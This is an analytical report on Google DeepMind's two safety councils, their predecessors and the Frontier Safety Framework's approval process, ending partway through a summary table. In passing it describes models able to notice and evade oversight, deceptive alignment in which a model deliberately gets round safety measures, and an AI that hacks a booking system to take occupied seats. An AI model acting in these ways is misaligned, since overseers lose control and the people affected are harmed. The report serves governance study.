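# Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and AGI Safety Council

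## Google DeepMind, its safety framework and the councils in brief

The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council are two internal committees at Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini AI models. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for severe risks from its most capable models, named both councils as overseers. Company executives lead the councils, and what the councils may decide depends a good deal on Google DeepMind's position within Google.

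### A unit of Google

DeepMind started in 2010 as an independent research lab, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI team started inside Google in 2011, to form Google DeepMind, as *The Verge* reported in *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. It has no outside shareholders, so an investor who wants a stake in it has to buy Alphabet shares. Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis set out the current chain of command in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* on 5 August 2026. Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had been its chief executive, became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, giving up what Nolan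 (2026) calls day-to-day management. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for frontier research, Gemini model development and the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users.

A company with its own investors has a separate board that could overrule its managers on a safety question, but Google DeepMind has no known equivalent. Google's management presumably gave the councils whatever authority they hold. Judging by the organisation chart, a dispute that the unit could not settle would go to Pichai and perhaps to Alphabet's directors, but Google has published no procedure for this.

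The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviews Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it will develop and use AI. Google first issued the principles in 2018 and rewrote them in February 2025. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from more powerful future systems and recommends safety measures.

### One model, from first test to release

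Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. It covers the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, for cyberattacks and for large-scale manipulation. It also covers models that might greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. To illustrate the procedure, suppose that Google DeepMind trains a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

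Google DeepMind sets its risk thresholds, called critical capability levels (CCLs), in advance. A CCL is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done to reduce that risk. To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. The only CCL for cyberattacks is reached when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not define "severe" numerically.

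Before the first release outside Google, staff test the model against that level. Most of the evidence comes from "early warning evaluations", which test specific attack scenarios. The testers try to give the model the extra tools and computing time that people are likely to give it later, because without them it may look weaker than it will be in use. A later version goes through the full assessment again only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the original case for release.

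The model might fall short of the critical level but cross the alert threshold, which is set slightly lower to catch a model line that might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. An alert does not stop a release. Under version 3.1, a model below every capability level automatically counts as an acceptable risk for both deployment and further development.

The alert leads to a response plan, which is whatever the company decides to do once a model crosses the threshold. Staff work out how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and in most cases the plan consists of safeguards. If staff judge that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That can be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means changing the threshold after a model has crossed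 it. It therefore matters who has to agree, and Version 3.1 doesn't name an approver for response plans.

Some months later a new version of the model reaches the critical level itself, which calls for two kinds of protection. The first is security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could strip out the safeguards. For this level Google DeepMind recommends a standard called Security Level 2+, which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It may accept weaker security if it judges the existing measures adequate, for example because they match what other developers apply to similar models. The second kind limits misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring traffic, closing abusive accounts and verifying users. Staff test these safeguards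 by attacking them, then write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains with the safeguards in place.

Because the model has reached a critical level, the assessment also needs a safety case, which is a written argument, open to assessment, that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) sets a slightly higher standard, under which the argument must also be convincing and rest on evidence that any remaining risk is low enough to accept.

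The case for the imaginary model might rest on tests in which attackers failed to get round the safeguards, on its small group of users, or on the fact that a competitor already sells a similar model with weaker protection, so one more adds little risk. Google DeepMind lists all of these as legitimate considerations. The last makes "acceptable" partly relative to the rest of the industry, so the same model with the same safeguards could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next because a rival had released a similar one first. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so it matters a lot which person or committee makes the judgement.

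Here, finally, somebody must approve. The release may go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, safety case included. Version 3.1 does not identify this function, and neither council's name appears anywhere in the document. The same phrase covers several decisions off the main path:

| Situation | Decision | Who decides under version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
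| Small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment | Accept the remaining risk | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Model crosses an alert threshold | Adopt a response plan | No approver named |
| Release outside Google of a model at a critical level | Accept the remaining risk and the safety case | "Appropriate governance function" |
| High-risk use inside Google of a model at a critical level for AI research | Accept the remaining risk and the safety case | "Appropriate governance function" |
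| Important change to a safety case after release | Review the change | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Updated framework, after a review at least once a year | Review the new text | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

The row on use inside Google applies only to models that could, for example, automate AI research. Google DeepMind's staff could keep using the cyberattack model internally without this approval, because the company judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders.

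Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of significant but less than severe harm. There are two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and one for models able to notice and evade oversight. A model that reaches one needs the governance function's approval before release but does not need a safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains that an alert threshold warns that a critical level may be near, whereas a tracked level marks a capability that matters in its own right.

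A model can be approved for release to a limited group, since a smaller audience lowers the remaining risk. On 30 September 2026, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Advising, reviewing, approving and blocking

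Companies use verbs fairly loosely when they describe what their safety committees do, so it is useful to distinguish four powers. The cyberattack model can illustrate them.

A body that can only advise leaves the decision to others. If it urged Google DeepMind to delay a model by three months, the managers could still release the model the next day. The AGI Futures Council, a group of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, is advisory. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes its job as offering "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. The AGI Safety Council seems to have a similar role, since Dragan and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it analyses risks and makes recommendations.

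Reviewers examine a piece of work against a standard and reach a finding. They are in a stronger position than advisers if teams have to submit their work, because they then see the evidence and leave a record that managers would have to explain away. But even if they found that a model breached the AI Principles, its release could proceed unless a rule tied the release to their finding. Google DeepMind calls the RSC an "internal review group" and says it advises research and product teams, which leaves unclear whether a team may carry on after a bad review.

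If a body has the power to approve work, the work cannot go ahead until the body agrees. Google writes that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", in a passage that mentions neither the RSC nor the AGI Safety Council. Neither that passage nor version 3.1 of the safety framework, which came out two months later, identifies the forum as the framework's "appropriate governance function", though that would be a natural inference.

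Blocking power is the power to stop something even when senior people want to go ahead. The power to refuse approval can amount to the same thing, but it is weaker if a superior can overrule the refusal or if the approving body sees only the cases that others choose to bring. If the forum turned down the cyberattack model but Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could reverse the decision, the forum would have no real power to block it. A body with full blocking power could also review a project that nobody had submitted, or halt a model already on the market.

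Google DeepMind states that its process is meant to prevent the release of models with unacceptable risks, without saying who would refuse the release. The GovAI reviewer makes the same complaint about the governance section of version 3.1, which is one paragraph long and does not specify who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

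### What is on the public record

The framework is the closest thing the councils have to a rulebook. Google DeepMind lists four versions, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. Comparing them is the best way to see which duties Google DeepMind has assigned to the councils and which it has since dropped or reworded.

Google DeepMind's reports on individual models show the framework in use. The company publishes short summaries in its *Model cards* and longer reports with some major releases. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers the risk areas one at a time, with tests by the company and by outside testers. Such documents are strong evidence of what Google DeepMind measured, but weaker evidence of who weighed the measurements and whether anyone objected.

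Google's annual responsibility reports and Google DeepMind's web pages describe the committees themselves. Both are the company's own accounts, written for the public, and the web pages can be hard to date. Google DeepMind's page about itself is undated and names Hassabis as chief executive, a post he gave up in August 2026. Pages can also change after their printed date. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) added a passage on version 3.1 to a post from the previous September. Google has also described the framework in a submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, but that text reflects version 2.0.

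Alphabet's securities filings differ from other sources because the company faces legal liability for misleading investors in them. They mostly concern Alphabet's board and the business as a whole. Press reports cover some of what the company leaves out. For instance, when Hassabis changed jobs, Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) noted that an update to the flagship Gemini model, planned for June, was still unreleased.

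As of early December 2026, neither council appears to have published a charter, a full list of members or minutes. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page gives each council one sentence, which names its leaders. Outsiders therefore can't learn who else sits on the councils, how often they meet or whether they vote.

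## Earlier oversight bodies at DeepMind and Google

Before they sold the company, DeepMind's founders wanted a check on its future owner. Over the following years, DeepMind and Google tried several kinds of oversight, some with outside members and one reportedly backed by a contract. Most had ended or dropped out of public view by the time Google DeepMind first mentioned either of the current councils. The exception is an internal review committee, which very probably became the RSC.

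### The ethics board from the 2014 sale

Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating, because he wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control of the research. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, gives the fullest account of what he obtained. According to a person familiar with the deal, both sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind built.

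On paper, this went well beyond advising on releases or approving them, because the board would control DeepMind's most important product even though Google would own the company. But Hodson relied on one anonymous source for the contract and another for the board's membership. The second source said all three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) were members. DeepMind never published the members' names and refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement.

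The power also seems to have applied only in narrow circumstances. Suleyman said in October 2017 that the board dealt with ethical questions about AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. A board with that remit would have had little to do with the products DeepMind built in the meantime. Its power would also have depended heavily on who decided whether a system counted as AGI, which neither company has explained.

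At least one early meeting included outsiders. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, quotes a passage about a meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The reviewer identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, presumably the same body. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there and later backed a rival, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed by them. People who know enough about AI to oversee a lab often have their own interests in the field, which may be part of why DeepMind kept the board's membership secret afterwards.

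Hodson's sources spoke of the board as still existing in 2019. Neither company appears to have announced its end.

### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind's second ethics group worked much more openly than the first. In February 2016 the company launched DeepMind Health, a division that built software for British hospitals, including Streams, an app meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required access to patients' records, so Suleyman set up a panel of independent reviewers alongside the division.

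The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it. The reviewers were unpaid. They could ask any question, look into any area and reach their own conclusions, according to DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the division's reply to their first report. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, pointed out in a comment for the Science Media Centre that they also had their own budget and had not signed non-disclosure agreements.

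The reviewers used this freedom in their first report, in July 2017, which warned that DeepMind's public reputation could undermine its work. Two days earlier, the UK's data protection regulator had found that the company's first hospital partnership, which involved 1.6 million patients' records, broke the law. Their 2018 report asked the company to be more open about how it planned to make money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'*.

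But the reviewers couldn't stop anything. Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, several people told Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who vote on a company's board, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the panel was the more radical arrangement, since its members owed the company no confidentiality and could speak in public. A non-executive director who loses a vote does usually have to keep quiet about it, but publicity only works on a company that minds the embarrassment, and it tends to come after the decision.

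In November 2018, five days after news of a new unit called Google Health, DeepMind announced that DeepMind Health would join it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. The takeover angered employees of the health division. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and Hodson thought this promise seemed to have been broken. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It said the reason for the merger was to create a single effort "with increased resources". The division's reviewers had no vote on any of this, and their 2018 report seems to have been their last.

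### Google's external council

Google's own attempt to bring in outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, was much shorter. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council had eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It was to meet four times in 2019, discuss hard cases under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition, and publish a summary.

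The council was purely advisory. Google chose the members, who were to offer "diverse perspectives", and kept control of every decision. Google employees petitioned for James's removal over her statements on transgender people and immigrants, and one member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, Google closed the council after nine days, apparently before it had met, saying only that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

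The employees objected to one appointee. Google could have replaced her, but it dissolved the whole council. Nothing in the council's founding terms prevented this, because it existed only as long as Google wanted it to.

### The talks about a separate legal structure

Meanwhile, DeepMind's managers wanted an arrangement that Google could not cancel so easily. They negotiated for more independence for years, until Google called off the talks in late April 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this the following month. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of the *Journal*'s report, lists a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use among the options. Either might have given DeepMind directors whose legal duties were separate from those of Alphabet's managers.

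DeepMind's finances probably weakened its bargaining position. The company lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, and much of its income came from services it sold to other Alphabet companies. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, another account of the *Journal*'s story, describes a parent company that covered those losses and was eager for a return.

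Singh reported that DeepMind, instead of getting a new structure, would have its work reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. If that board replaced the one in the 2014 contract, control passed from a panel that included DeepMind's founders to one with a Google majority. Google does not seem to have said publicly whether the new board replaced the earlier one or whether the contract still holds.

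### The Institutional Review Committee

While these larger arrangements came and went, DeepMind also had an internal Institutional Review Committee (IRC), which met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) gives the best description of it. Its rotating members came from among the company's machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and experts in safety, security and policy. They worked from DeepMind's Operating Principles, which ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, among other things.

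The committee could suggest that a team change or slow its research and could point out projects that needed outside advice. According to Schuett and colleagues' *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, it also oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy. DeepMind never said whether a team could ignore the committee.

Its one well-documented case is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, a problem biologists had struggled with for 50 years. While preparing for an international prediction contest in 2020, DeepMind's staff realised that the system might be good enough to matter outside the lab. They had to decide what to publish and in what form. Because they lacked expertise in many of the risks, they consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

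The most serious worry was that someone might use the predictions to cause harm with proteins. Around the time DeepMind greatly expanded its database in 2022, TIME recalled a study in which researchers found that small changes to drug-discovery software could make it propose nerve agents. DeepMind was cautious at first, but the discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make such harm meaningfully easier, because someone who knows a protein's shape still faces many practical obstacles to using it as a weapon. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free access. They also thought that future systems would need a fresh assessment, so the finding applied only to AlphaFold.

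DeepMind also considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence, but experimental biologists persuaded it not to. They wanted every prediction, with a reliable confidence score for each part, so that they could judge when to trust it and when to use another method. Low confidence also turned out to be informative, because it often indicates that a protein has no fixed shape (TNW, *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety*, 2023). DeepMind kept these predictions and labelled them clearly.

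The specialists also worried that a free tool would mostly help well-funded scientists. They urged DeepMind to support neglected fields directly, and it partnered with groups working on tropical diseases and on enzymes that break down plastic.

The IRC then endorsed a package of releases: two papers in *Nature* with open source code, those partnerships, and a free database run with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body. The database first covered every protein in the human body and later grew to more than 200 million structures. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

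The AlphaFold review is a good example of consultation, and the change over low-confidence predictions is specific enough to be believable. But the review is weak evidence of the committee's power. DeepMind's own executives told the story more than a year after the first release, and they describe no disagreement inside the committee. They do not name the specialists or say what the IRC added to their advice. Most of the outside pressure was to release more, which DeepMind was happy to do. AlphaFold was also a free scientific tool with no sales team pushing for its release, so the review can't show what the IRC would have done with a product that Google badly wanted to ship.

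### Did the committee become the RSC?

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced that it renamed the IRC as the RSC, but there is strong evidence that it did. In September 2022 the company presented the IRC as its review body and did not mention an RSC. In June 2023 TNW's article, based on an interview with the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, still referred to an internal review committee with the same mix of members. The earliest known public mention of the RSC is in Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, dated 27 October 2023, where the company wrote that the RSC had been meeting regularly for more than five years. Since no earlier public mention of the RSC is known, the council almost certainly met under another name before then.

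Similar wording also suggests a link between the IRC and the RSC. DeepMind introduced the IRC in 2022 to help teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm". On its *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google DeepMind uses the same phrase for the RSC, calls it "longstanding" and lists nearly the same things for it to review.

*Human participants in AI research* (2023) gives 2019 as the year DeepMind established the IRC, but five years before October 2023 is 2018. The 2019 date may come from confusing the IRC with a separate Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee. DeepMind (2022) wrote that it had created this committee more than three years before November 2022 and that the committee oversees experiments on people, which is the kind of review the paper was about.

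If the IRC did become the RSC, its membership and its standard changed along with its name. These changes happened in the months around the merger with Google Brain, which would be a natural time for them. The 2023 submission describes the RSC as a rotating set of senior leaders, where the IRC had been a rotating set of experts, although many people could be both. The standard changed from DeepMind's Operating Principles to Google's AI Principles. DeepMind had called the two sets consistent, but Google can rewrite its principles without asking DeepMind, and it rewrote them in 2025.

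The same submission mentions a "Responsible AI Council", which is easy to confuse with the RSC. The Responsible AI Council was a Google body that included senior executives and was set up to assess new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. Google DeepMind described the RSC separately, as its own council.

The AGI Safety Council has no known predecessor, unless one counts the 2014 board, which had a similar subject. Its earliest known public mention is in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, April 2024), published a month before the first version of the safety framework. The paper names the council alongside the RSC and cites a 2023 DeepMind document in the same sentence, so the name may have been public a little earlier. It does not give a start date for the council.

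### Outsiders and legal power

None of these bodies is known to have had both outside members and veto power. The health reviewers were independent and could embarrass the company, but they had no vote. The external council had no vote either, and it didn't have time to offer an opinion. The 2014 board reportedly had real legal power, but its only identified members were the founders. After 2019, outsiders mostly took part as consultants on particular projects, such as AlphaFold, and a company can choose whom it consults and when.

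Google gave practical explanations, saying that the external council couldn't function and that the health merger would bring more resources. Both may be true, and an outside panel is plainly hard to run when its members quarrel, leak or start competitors. Critics think Google accepts oversight only until it gets in the way. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, calls the 2014 sale a cautionary tale. It argues that Hassabis sold on conditions meant to prevent uses such as autonomous weapons, and that Google has since agreed to let the US military use its models for almost anything. Neither side has published the 2014 contract, which would do much to settle whether Google broke a promise or the promise never covered such military use.

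Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis was also protected by the loyalty of researchers whom Google did not want to lose to Facebook or Apple. This protection was never a legal power, and it depended on his position. According to *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026), he gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026, and moments later several senior researchers announced that they were leaving.

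## Who leads the two councils and what each is asked to do

All three leaders Google DeepMind has named for its current councils are its own executives. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. The company does not appear to have named any other member of either council.

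### The people on the RSC

Ibrahim was already chief operating officer when TNW interviewed her in June 2023. She had also helped Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write their 2022 account of the AlphaFold review, so her connection with internal review goes back to the RSC's probable predecessor.

King works on responsibility full time. She was still a senior director in April 2025 and was a vice president by February 2026, when she co-wrote *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). She sets the company's responsible-AI strategy, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a June 2026 *Guardian* profile of one of her colleagues.

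King's interviews deal more with testing than with the council. When POLITICO asked her in August 2024 to name an overhyped technology, she chose tools for evaluating AI, although her council relies on evaluation results (Robertson, *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King*, 2024). She called the attention they were getting "somewhat premature" because researchers still disagreed about how evaluations should work and what makes a good one. She added that even "red-teaming", which roughly means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, meant different things to different groups. By February 2025 she was a little more hopeful. She told Semafor that models that write out their reasoning might be easier to understand, much as a school exam shows more when pupils explain their thinking.

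The other members are harder to identify. Google DeepMind (2023) wrote in its submission for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the rotating senior leaders were meant to represent different teams and functions. Some presumably come from the teams that build the models under review, so they would understand the technology well but might also have colleagues waiting for a favourable answer. Because members rotate, the chairs and staff probably hold much of the council's knowledge of past cases.

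### Recommendations, conditions and advice

The 2023 submission describes the RSC's task more specifically than the company usually does. The council recommends whether a model should proceed to further development or deployment, and it can recommend safety and ethics conditions. For the hypothetical cyberattack model, it might recommend release only to vetted security firms.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of models, uses similarly advisory language. It calls the RSC "our governance body" and says that the council "informs release decisions". Under this wording, a team could probably release a model that the council had advised against. But it would be awkward to ignore a council that the chief operating officer co-chairs, and this informal influence may matter more than the wording.

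Google DeepMind has occasionally described the RSC's role in stronger terms. In December 2025 it announced a research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the RSC monitors emerging risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments and helps to "implement relevant technical and policy mitigations". If the RSC put safeguards in place itself, it would later have to judge its own work.

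I would not read too much into "implement", however.

In 2023, the teams building a model put safeguards in place, with help from colleagues elsewhere in the company, while the council held its reviews. The council could also prompt staff to develop new safeguards. The company gave SynthID, a watermarking tool that helps people identify AI-generated content, as an example, but did not explain what the council had asked for.

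### One model's route to the council

A team called Responsible Development and Innovation does much of the preparation. Gemini 2.5 can illustrate the process, although Google DeepMind described the early steps in 2023 and may have changed them before building the model.

When researchers propose a new model or an update, the team works out whether it could raise ethical or safety problems. If so, the team and the developers carry out an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which sets out the model's risks and benefits, how they might arise, and what the developers intend to do about them. Staff update the assessment as the model develops, and for some models they commission research or consult outside experts. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first Gemini models, calls similar work on products "impact assessments". Google built Gemini 2.5 partly to work as an agent, which carries out tasks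 as well as answering questions, so its assessment may well have covered the harm a mistaken action could do.

The RSC reviews early assessments of new capabilities and gives feedback while the developers are still at work. This timing helps because a team can change its plans more easily before training than just before a launch.

An undated Google job advertisement, *Emerging Impacts Manager, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind*, gives some idea of who prepares cases for the RSC. The manager leads ethics and safety reviews, runs workshops, consults outside experts and "frequently" presents project assessments to the council. Google asked for five years' experience of AI ethics and safety in governance, policy, law or research, and preferred but did not require experience with technical AI models. The base salary was $212,000 to $231,000.

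The manager is also supposed to engage early with model teams and help them "navigate governance considerations". The same employee may therefore help a team prepare for its review and then present the project to the reviewers. This person knows the project well and can raise problems while they are still easier to fix. But the council may hear about a model mainly from someone who has spent months working with its developers and will need their cooperation on the next project.

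During development, Google DeepMind also uses automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make the model respond unsafely or unhelpfully. Staff use the failures to improve the training data. This makes the model better, but a good score on the same kind of test may then show only that the model has learned to pass that kind of test.

Once the model is trained, a group outside the development team runs "assurance evaluations" to check it for review and release. The group keeps its test data from the developers so that they cannot train the model on the questions, which makes a good result better evidence of how the model will behave with the public. The testers are independent of the developers but presumably still work for Google.

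The RSC reviews these results and advises on the release. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 2.5 for the dangerous capabilities in its safety framework, including deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately gets around safety measures because its goals differ from its instructions. These tests concern the most severe risks, but the company described them separately from the assurance evaluations and did not say whether the RSC sees the results.

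The Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google has not explained whether the forum receives the Responsibility and Safety Council's recommendation in writing, or whether it must give reasons for rejecting one.

Products built on the model go through a further review. For the first Gemini models, Google's own AI Principles team assessed products such as Gemini Advanced, a version of the chatbot, before launch. A review of the version for business customers led to extra safety tests on business data and more safeguards. Dividing the reviews this way made sense when Google DeepMind supplied models and other parts of Google turned them into products. The reason for the division is less clear now that Kavukcuoglu runs both model development and the Gemini app. The RSC could review the app as one of Google DeepMind's projects, but Google has not announced that it does.

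### A looser standard since February 2025

Whenever Google rewrites its AI Principles, it changes what the RSC can object to. The 2018 version had seven objectives, including social benefit, safety, privacy and the avoidance of unfair bias. It also listed four kinds of technology that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people
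- surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights.

In September 2024, Google DeepMind still presented its pledges against lethal autonomous weapons as part of its governance. Belias's slide presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* listed them directly below the two councils.

Google removed the list in February 2025. The new principles have three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the change and argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims that include national security. In its 2026 report, Google explained the update more blandly, saying it reflected the company's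 latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

Suppose a team proposes software that helps a military drone choose targets. The 2018 principles would have ruled out the project if the software's main purpose was to injure people, whatever its benefits. Under the 2025 principles, a reviewer has to ask whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and whether the project has suitable human oversight and respects international law and human rights. An opponent of the project could still win the argument, but would have to persuade colleagues who might sincerely believe the software would save lives.

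The rules for an ordinary chatbot have changed much less. The 2018 list allowed technologies with a material risk of harm if Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the new version keeps almost the same test. Most of the RSC's cases probably involve products like chatbots, so the revision may have made little difference to a typical Gemini review. It matters far more for military and surveillance work, if such work reaches the council. Google might treat a contract to supply an existing model to an army as a matter for its cloud business, and it has not said whether the RSC would review one.

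### The AGI Safety Council

Legg co-wrote the April 2025 post with Dragan and two others. It describes his council's work as analysis and recommendations. This is probably the best evidence of the council's formal role, since its leader could have claimed more. The company's other standard description, which Belias also used, is that the council works with the RSC to "safeguard" processes, systems and research against extreme risks. This description includes no procedure for intervening, though "safeguard" suggests a power to do so. However, an earlier version of the safety framework listed both councils among the bodies that might approve response plans.

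In spring 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an AGI Safety Manager to run the AGI Safety Council's operations and write the analyses and reports that inform its decisions. The manager would be the "first operational hire" supporting the council and would help define how it worked. Applications closed on 6 May, eleven days before the company published the first version of its safety framework. The council therefore probably had little dedicated staff and no settled routine at that point, unlike the older RSC.

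According to the advertisement, the council is concerned with extreme risks from misuse, misalignment and structural causes. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment means that the system pursues a goal people did not intend. Dragan and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the booking system to take occupied seats. Structural risks arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so correcting any one model might not prevent the harm. These risks are hard for a committee inside a single company to address, because it can mostly recommend changes only to that company's own behaviour.

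Separate research teams develop many of the technical safety measures. They work on ways for AI systems to help people judge answers too complex to check unaided, such as by having the systems debate each other. They also build monitors that block suspicious actions or flag them for review, and study how to make a model's decisions easier to understand. Legg has also led part of this work. TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, an undated speaker biography, lists him as leader of the Technical AGI Safety team. Research findings can therefore reach the council quickly, but Legg, as its leader, may also have to assess methods that his own team invented.

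Outside organisations also contribute to the same work, though none is known to have a seat on the council. Apollo Research and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI safety, advised Google DeepMind on the misalignment section of the February 2025 framework.

Dragan and colleagues wrote that the AGI Safety Council works closely with the RSC to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. If researchers wanted to train a model to improve its own training methods, for instance, the RSC might ask who could misuse it and whether the benefits justified the risks, while the AGI Safety Council might focus on whether people could still control the model. The AI Principles offer little detailed guidance on control, while the capability levels in the safety framework are much more specific. Google DeepMind has not explained whether such a project must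 go to both councils, or who decides if they disagree.

Not long before, in October 2023, the company was exploring a more powerful kind of committee as part of a system that would give each frontier model a risk category before training, based on how similar models had performed. The category would determine the safeguards. Developers who wanted to relax them could submit the model to an expert committee, which could change the category, a power close to approval. Google DeepMind did not name the committee, and there is no direct evidence that the AGI Safety Council grew out of the idea.

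### The three leaders in autumn 2026

Google DeepMind still named Ibrahim, King and Legg on its *Responsibility & Safety* page in early September 2026, and the page was unchanged in late November. This is weak evidence that they still held their council posts that autumn, because the company has also left Hassabis's old title on its page about itself. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any dated confirmation for that period. The April 2025 post is stronger evidence but much older.

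In their messages to staff in August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis did not mention either council or any of the three leaders. Hassabis expressed confidence in the rest of Google DeepMind's executive team, which suggests he expected most of it to stay. King's position is the least certain, because Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people into its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). If King moved with the team, either the RSC now has a co-chair from outside Google DeepMind or someone else has replaced her.

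The table gives each council's leaders, task and power as Google DeepMind described them on the dates shown.

| Council | Aspect | Description | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Leaders | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, co-chairs | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 |
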